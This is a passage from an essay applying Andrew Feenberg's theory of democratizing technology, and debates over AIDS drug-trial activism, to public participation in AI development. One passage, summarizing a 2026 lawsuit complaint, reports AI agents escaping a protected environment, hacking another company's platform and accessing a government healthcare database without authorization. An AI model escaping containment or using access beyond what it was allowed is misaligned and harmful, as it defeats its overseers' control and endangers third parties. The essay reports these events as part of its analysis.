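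Feenberg gives a better answer in *Questioning Technology*, which Doppelt summarizes. The people a technical system affects rarely live in one electoral district. Patients who want to enter drug trials are scattered across the country, so no elected politician specifically represents them, and they form a public of their own. Feenberg's ideal, "deep democratization", would make it normal for everyone in such a system to help shape it. Representativeness then becomes a practical problem of choosing good representatives. The community advisory boards at trial sites were a modest start.

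The work of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas supports the objection about expert autonomy. He thinks modern societies make progress partly by treating questions of fact, morality and feeling separately, but the activists deliberately combined moral and scientific arguments. Feenberg responds with Habermas's own early idea of the public sphere, the informal discussion on which formal democracy depends. He argues that technology can have a public sphere too, because technical principles don't settle every design question.

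Feenberg also thinks experts misunderstand their own independence. They believe their profession runs itself because they have forgotten the earlier protests whose results they now defend. For example, hospital staff once fiercely resisted letting husbands into labor rooms. According to Feenberg, a profession preserves its autonomy through its ability to "translate politics into rational technical terms".

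The dispute over entry criteria fits this description well. Activists complained that the rules were unfair, and David Byar restated the complaint as a point about random assignment. In many trials, the demand to abolish placebos could not be restated in the experts' terms, and there the activists gave way. In both disputes the experts kept applying their own standards, as Feenberg would expect.

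His reply is weaker on what happens if they translate badly. Feenberg says that natural science becomes more independent of direct public intervention as it matures, while technology stays open to such intervention because people live with the results. But a clinical trial is a technology for producing scientific knowledge. A bad trial may make a useless drug appear to work, and patients may take the drug for years before anyone finds out, whereas a bad boiler's failure is obvious when it bursts. The experts' independence therefore matters more in clinical trials than in most of Feenberg's other examples.

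### Doppelt's demand for a standard

Gerald Doppelt put a more basic criticism to Feenberg at a philosophy conference in Albuquerque in April 2000. Doppelt agrees that technology embodies choices people could have made differently, but he doesn't think this tells us which choices would be democratic.

Doppelt denies that a change is democratic just because users gain power over a design. Office workers might win slightly safer equipment, for example, while other people, whom nobody consulted, lose their jobs as a result. He also considers the Minitel case an ordinary market process, in which customers found a new use for a product and the supplier made money from it. Feenberg too distinguishes responding to consumers from democratic control, but he makes an exception for the Minitel because its users opened up a new space for public discussion.

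The dispute over saquinavir shows why Doppelt's question matters. The Treatment Action Group and Project Inform were both acting on behalf of patients, using influence that patients had won. A theory that values patients' agency gives us reason to welcome their dispute, but no way to decide which side should have prevailed.

Doppelt also thinks Feenberg underestimates private property as an obstacle to change. Feenberg mostly attacks the claim that experts know the one efficient design. But managers can refuse a change simply because the company owns the technology, and many people consider this a legitimate reason, a view Doppelt traces to John Locke's defense of property rights. To overcome this view, he argues, workers or users must show that they have rights that outweigh the owner's.

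Property rights limited what the AIDS activists could achieve. In September 1989, members of ACT UP got inside the New York Stock Exchange to protest against the price of AZT, and a few days later Burroughs Wellcome cut the price by 20 percent. But the company kept its patent and continued to set the price. Doppelt notes that many people still lacked access to the expensive drug combinations of the late 1990s.

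Doppelt's deepest disagreement with Feenberg is about what democracy is for. Some theorists emphasize political agency, meaning a voice in collective decisions, while others emphasize equality, by which Doppelt means equal rights, opportunities and dignity, including people's control over their own lives. He thinks Feenberg's theory depends on agency but his examples depend on equality. For instance, when German and Scandinavian unions gained a share in management, Feenberg was disappointed that no major changes in technical codes followed. If agency were enough, the unions' new role should have pleased him. Doppelt's model case is wheelchair ramps. They let disabled people exercise the same rights as everyone else, so he would call them democratic even if officials had built them without being asked.

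Near the end of the essay, Feenberg applies this standard to the AIDS campaign. He considers it a powerful case of democratizing technology, mainly because of who the activists were. Many Americans despised gay men and regarded AIDS as a punishment for their behavior. By changing the trials, and through related political gains, the activists won some respect and citizenship for people whom society had treated as outcasts. Feenberg doesn't treat their success as its own justification, since he also argues that their demand was morally legitimate.

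In his reply, "Democratizing Technology: Interests, Codes, Rights", Feenberg rejects this reading because he regards the link with gay rights as a coincidence. He also calls the choice between agency and equality a false dichotomy. AIDS patients sought influence over research to get better access to care and more respect for the freedom and dignity of the dying. He agrees that the same benefits would have been "substantively democratic" if officials had granted them unprompted. But officials seldom do, and he thinks full democratization involves some kind of public process.

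Feenberg takes his standard from what he calls the humanistic tradition, which judges a society by how fully it lets people develop their capacities. He draws the content of this ideal from history, particularly democratic revolutions, the abolition of slavery and universal education. This standard lets him condemn racist movements, however much agency they give their members. On property, he replies that companies rarely rely on ownership alone when public health or safety is at stake. They usually claim that their control is also efficient, and he uses his theory to challenge that claim.

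If ALS patients had won the same reforms in 1990, Feenberg would have called it the same kind of victory as the AIDS activists'. Doppelt would have had to look for some inequality that the reforms corrected. He might have found one in the way society treats disabled people, but he couldn't have used his main argument about AIDS. Feenberg's account therefore explains more easily why the reforms mattered to patients in general, while Doppelt's better explains why they meant so much to gay men, who were fighting prejudice as well as a disease. Feenberg still has no rule for conflicts between patients, all of whom have capacities to develop, though he accepts that political philosophy can help.

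### Local reforms and the world market

Tyler Veak criticized Feenberg from the left at a conference in San Jose in 1999. In *Do We Need a Critical Theory of Technology?*, Feenberg summarizes Veak's charge that he concentrates on local struggles and forgets the world market, which turns everything it touches into consumer capitalism. Veak thought that even the AIDS patients' struggle for experimental treatment had ultimately failed, and he attributed this view to Epstein. Feenberg points out that Epstein reached the opposite conclusion.

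Feenberg replies that nobody has to choose between criticizing technology and criticizing capitalism. The women's movement and the civil rights movement changed people's lives without abolishing capitalism. He claims only that struggles over technology exist and that they preserve people's ability to act in societies run by experts. He thinks these struggles could eventually matter to the economic system, because managers use technology to control workers and different designs could weaken that control. He adds that no struggle over technology had yet challenged capitalism as a whole.

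The later history of AIDS treatment gives some support to both Feenberg and his critics, Doppelt and Veak. The drug combinations that cut deaths in rich countries from 1996 cost more than $10,000 a year, far more than most people with HIV, who lived in Africa, could afford. Reforms to American trials did not change that, as Veak would have predicted. But in 1998 South African activists, who had learned from ACT UP, founded the Treatment Action Campaign to demand affordable drugs. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a combination for $350 a year, and 39 drug companies dropped a lawsuit against a South African law that would make medicines cheaper. Activists had extended a local struggle to the world market, but they now had to challenge patents directly, which is closer to what Doppelt and Veak thought necessary.

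In *Technical politics*, a book on Feenberg's theory, Graeme Kirkpatrick (2020) sees the theory's central aim as connecting local action to large-scale change. He traces Feenberg's optimism to the May 1968 uprising in Paris, where Feenberg saw students and workers briefly take over some state functions. Kirkpatrick compares him favorably with Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who want to transform technology on a large scale but dismiss small popular efforts as "folk" politics and don't explain who will carry this out. Feenberg at least begins with things people have done. Kirkpatrick also warns that a theory with so many sources risks forcing together ideas that don't fit.

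The AIDS campaign is a good example of the small beginnings Kirkpatrick has in mind, but weak evidence that such beginnings lead to a different kind of society. The Reagan White House and the *Wall Street Journal* supported some of the same reforms because they wanted a freer market in drugs.

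## How far the AIDS case carries over to public participation in AI

### What Feenberg has said about AI

Feenberg doesn't appear to have applied the AIDS case to AI. In the introduction to *Alternative Modernity*, he mentions AI once, at the end of a list of fields that public controversy had reached by 1995. He groups it with the human genome project as a "theoretical" field where the debate was less visible.

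Feenberg's later work doesn't discuss how the AIDS case applies to AI. The interview that he and McCarthy published in 2023 covers HIV, vaccines and climate change but not AI. In the closest passage in *Critical Constructivism*, he blames the few corporations that control the internet for its surveillance and targeted advertising. Other writers have used his idea of technical codes to argue that the pursuit of profit shapes today's AI, but they don't draw on the AIDS campaign. Feenberg didn't make the comparison that follows, though it uses his concepts.

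In 1995 Feenberg expected activism to lead to "new types of public consultation" about technology, but by 2023 he doubted that democratic interventions should become institutions at all. He thought the public acts mainly through "protests, lawsuits, and boycotts" rather than through bodies like citizen juries. He also thought it usually acts after the fact, because people have to feel the effects of a technology before they care enough to have an opinion. On this later view, a lawsuit against an AI company is a more typical intervention than a survey the company runs.

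### How the two situations compare

AIDS researchers couldn't run their trials without patients' cooperation. AI developers also depend on the public, but the public has less leverage over them. Developers train their models largely on text and images that people have already published. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) cites research that describes the people who generate this data as "co-designers" of the models. Most of them never knew they were contributing, so they had no chance to refuse. Users can leave, which costs a company money, but the company can usually keep developing models without any particular group of them.

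AI developers depend most on their own technical staff. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) reviews three examples of activism by AI researchers and engineers, and stresses their recognized expertise and their access to top decision-makers. In 2018, for instance, thousands of Google employees objected to a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. These employees could withhold their cooperation, much as the AIDS patients could. But they were experts, so their success is weak evidence of what lay people can do.

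Neff (2025) argues in *Can Democracy Survive AI?* that AI inherently tends toward centralization. If so, the public's weak position comes partly from the technology. Feenberg would probably blame the companies that control AI's design, as he does with the internet.

The patients also knew things the researchers didn't. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) distinguishes people who can talk fluently about a science from people who can contribute to solving a problem, and argues that citizens more often help by bringing a new practical expertise of their own. The AIDS activists brought such expertise and could also talk fluently about the science.

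Users of AI have practical knowledge too. A teacher sees what happens to students' writing when a chatbot does their homework, and a nurse may notice that an automated alert is often wrong. But everyday use doesn't teach anyone whether the next model could help somebody build a biological weapon. Lay people have to rely on experts to judge that kind of risk, and the experts disagree.

Feenberg wants to welcome lay knowledge but not campaigns against vaccines. He points out that experts eventually absorb a sound complaint. The car industry resisted demands for cleaner air, but the public's concerns are now in its engineering textbooks. Doctors will never accept the anti-vaccine movement's ideas, so that protest goes on forever. Whether experts came to accept a complaint is a reasonable test for old controversies, but it's much less useful while they are still arguing, as they are about the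 dangers of advanced AI.

The activists could direct their demands at a single agency, the FDA, which could change many of the rules they objected to. American AI campaigners have no comparable agency. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported that President Trump had so far encouraged the companies to police themselves and that Congress had stopped short of regulating them, though the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections might change that.

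Campaigners and state governments therefore fall back on laws written for other purposes. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that Florida is using its general law on deceptive trade practices against OpenAI and has asked a court to declare ChatGPT's sale in the state a public nuisance. A court can order a company to pay damages or stop doing something. It is less suited to working with users for several years to revise the rules, as the government's AIDS trial network did with patients.

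The largest difference is in what the campaigners want. AIDS activists wanted faster access to products that companies were eager to sell, which helped them find allies among opponents of regulation. People who want AI developers to slow down are asking companies to give up revenue. The risks also fall on different people. A dying patient who took an untested drug mainly risked his own health, so "It's my life" was a strong argument for access to AZT. That argument doesn't justify releasing a dangerous AI model, because the model can hurt people who have never used it.

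ACT UP itself now protests against an AI system. Gay City News' *ACT UP honors Mark Milano, targets ICE and Palantir* describes its members' march on the New York offices of Palantir, which has a $30 million government contract to track immigrants with AI.

Some people want AI to move faster. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a September 2026 antitrust suit claiming that the companies coordinated a slowdown, potentially harming paid subscribers. A subscriber waiting for a better chatbot is in a very different position from someone with AIDS in 1986. A person with ALS might be in a similar position, if faster AI development would produce a treatment in time. In Feenberg's terms, that person has a participant interest in speed, but everyone exposed to the risks has an interest in caution.

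The opposition to nuclear power, which Feenberg also discusses, is a better precedent than AIDS activism for campaigns to restrain a technology. In 1995 he contrasted it with the movement for natural childbirth, which hospitals adapted to. In his account, the nuclear industry became fixated on unsafe designs in the 1960s and couldn't adapt to the standards of the next two decades. When the industry clashed with public opinion, "technology lost". He doesn't consider this a happy ending, and he suggests that involving the public earlier might have avoided such problems.

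### OpenAI's survey on how its models should behave

In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of a public consultation on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It had shown more than 1,000 people in various countries several possible answers to sensitive questions, and asked them which they preferred and why. It then compared their preferences with the Model Spec and found that they mostly matched. Where they didn't, OpenAI drew up possible changes, and its staff adopted some and postponed or rejected others.

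The participants had some effect on the rules, but they could only say which answers they preferred. OpenAI chose the questions and made the final decision on the changes. Nobody could use the survey to ask whether the company should build a more powerful model. If the FDA had responded to ACT UP by asking patients to rate several versions of a consent form, it might have produced a better form, but the criteria for entering trials would have stayed the same.

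The survey does have one advantage over the AIDS campaign, since a thousand people from many countries are probably a more varied group than the members of ACT UP in New York. But the participants answered separately, with no meetings where they could learn from each other and no organization that could object when OpenAI rejected a proposal. Feenberg values participation because it develops people's abilities, and ranking a few chatbot answers does little to develop them.

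### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Users had more influence on OpenAI when they protested a decision it had made without consulting them. On August 7, 2025, the company released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users missed GPT-4o's warmer manner, and some had come to think of it as a friend or a partner. They complained on social media and threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and within days OpenAI made the old model available again to paying users.

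These users had no formal power, but OpenAI wanted their business, and they knew something the company had missed when it treated GPT-4o as a tool it could replace with a better one. The designers of the Minitel had made a similar mistake. Doppelt would presumably call both cases ordinary market behavior. People argued in public about GPT-4o more than they usually do when customers switch brands, but his view has some support, since OpenAI restored the model only for people who paid.

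The victory lasted about six months. In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Its admirers protested again, without success. The AIDS activists had turned their early concessions into formal rules and seats on committees, so officials couldn't easily withdraw them. GPT-4o's users had won only a decision by OpenAI, which the company could reverse.

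Other people wanted OpenAI to restrict its chatbot. Adam Raine, a California teenager, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued the company that August. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists their claims, which include defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. A month after the suit, OpenAI introduced parental controls. The suit and the publicity probably hastened the change, which no court had ordered. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against the company in February 2026.

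The Raines and the defenders of GPT-4o all had participant interests in the design of ChatGPT. The Raines believed that it had helped to kill their son, while GPT-4o's defenders knew how comforting a chatbot could be. As in the dispute over saquinavir, Feenberg's theory gives us no way to decide which side should prevail.

### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

The most ambitious of these interventions began on November 12, 2026, when four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes the suit as an attempt to block further development of the most advanced models. One plaintiff, Public Citizen, is a consumer group that has long pressed the FDA to be stricter about approving drugs, and it would have disagreed with many AIDS activists about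 how much risk to accept.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) starts with an incident from July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a supposedly protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI took days to notice. The complaint also lists later discoveries, including an agent's unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs want the court to treat five practices as unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and developing superintelligence.

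The nonprofits chose whom to sue and what to ask for, but a judge will decide the rest. As of the day after they filed, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded. California's unfair competition law also requires private plaintiffs to show that they themselves have lost money or property, which is awkward for groups whose main complaint is about a danger to everyone.

The plaintiffs object that the companies treat the development of unsafe products "as inevitable", and Feenberg has spent much of his career arguing that technology doesn't follow an inevitable path. In *Critical Constructivism*, he says that public interventions respond to a specific technical issue, mix technical with ordinary language, and appeal to experts to change a design. The plaintiffs clearly do the first two. But they ask the companies to stop, while Feenberg's favorite cases end with a better design that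 satisfies both sides.

A court could bring it closer to those cases by letting development continue once the companies had shown that they could contain their systems. That would resemble the rules on steamboat boilers, but it would work only if engineers knew how to meet the standard, and the nuclear industry's failure to do so suggests they might not. Feenberg's expectation that people will mostly intervene after the fact is also less reassuring here. Congress could learn from decades of boiler explosions, but the disaster the plaintiffs fear might leave nobody able to learn from it.

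### Does consultation without power only help the developers?

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban policy, ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder by how much power they give people. She put consultation in the middle, among the forms she called tokenism, because officials can listen to everyone and then do as they like. Critics make the same complaint about AI companies. A developer that surveys the public can claim popular support for rules it would have chosen anyway. One could suspect this of OpenAI, which found that most people agreed with its Model Spec.

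*Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) criticizes an earlier OpenAI program that paid ten teams to design ways of collecting public views. It argues that the program assumed participation should work on a huge scale and produce abstract principles that people agree on. *Is Critical Constructivism Critical Enough?* (2022), a chapter on Feenberg, draws on the French philosopher Jacques Rancière, who thought that consensus shuts out the disagreement central to politics. Feenberg made a similar point in 1995 when he wrote that politicizing technology is "all about dissensus". The AIDS activists got their seats after turning up uninvited, which people cannot do in a survey.

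Technical methods can't settle the matter either. Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, or on a written list of principles. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that both methods are compatible with rule by experts as well as democracy, because somebody still has to decide whose ratings or principles to use.

Defenders of these exercises reply that consultation can be a first step. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a scale of "democracy levels", from minimal consultation to real collective control, so that outsiders can see how much authority a developer has given up. Some evidence suggests that small steps can affect a product. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model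 on the results. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from this work to the list it used for its Claude models, though the company chose which principle to take.

*Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) recommends organizing participation within particular fields, such as clinical care, because a general-purpose model has so many uses that it's hard to say who should help design it. Patients and nurses could then argue about a system whose effects they know. They would have some of the advantages the AIDS activists had, but this approach wouldn't give anyone a say over whether developers should build the underlying model.

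In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues against broad participation because it takes a lot of time and money and can create new injustices. He would rather make public administration more democratic. The AIDS case partly supports him, since the activists got much of what they wanted by changing how government agencies worked. But the agencies changed because patients had organized, learned the science and made the old rules hard to enforce. An AI regulator would probably need similar outside pressure, and the people applying it would have less to bargain with than the patients, whom researchers needed for their trials.
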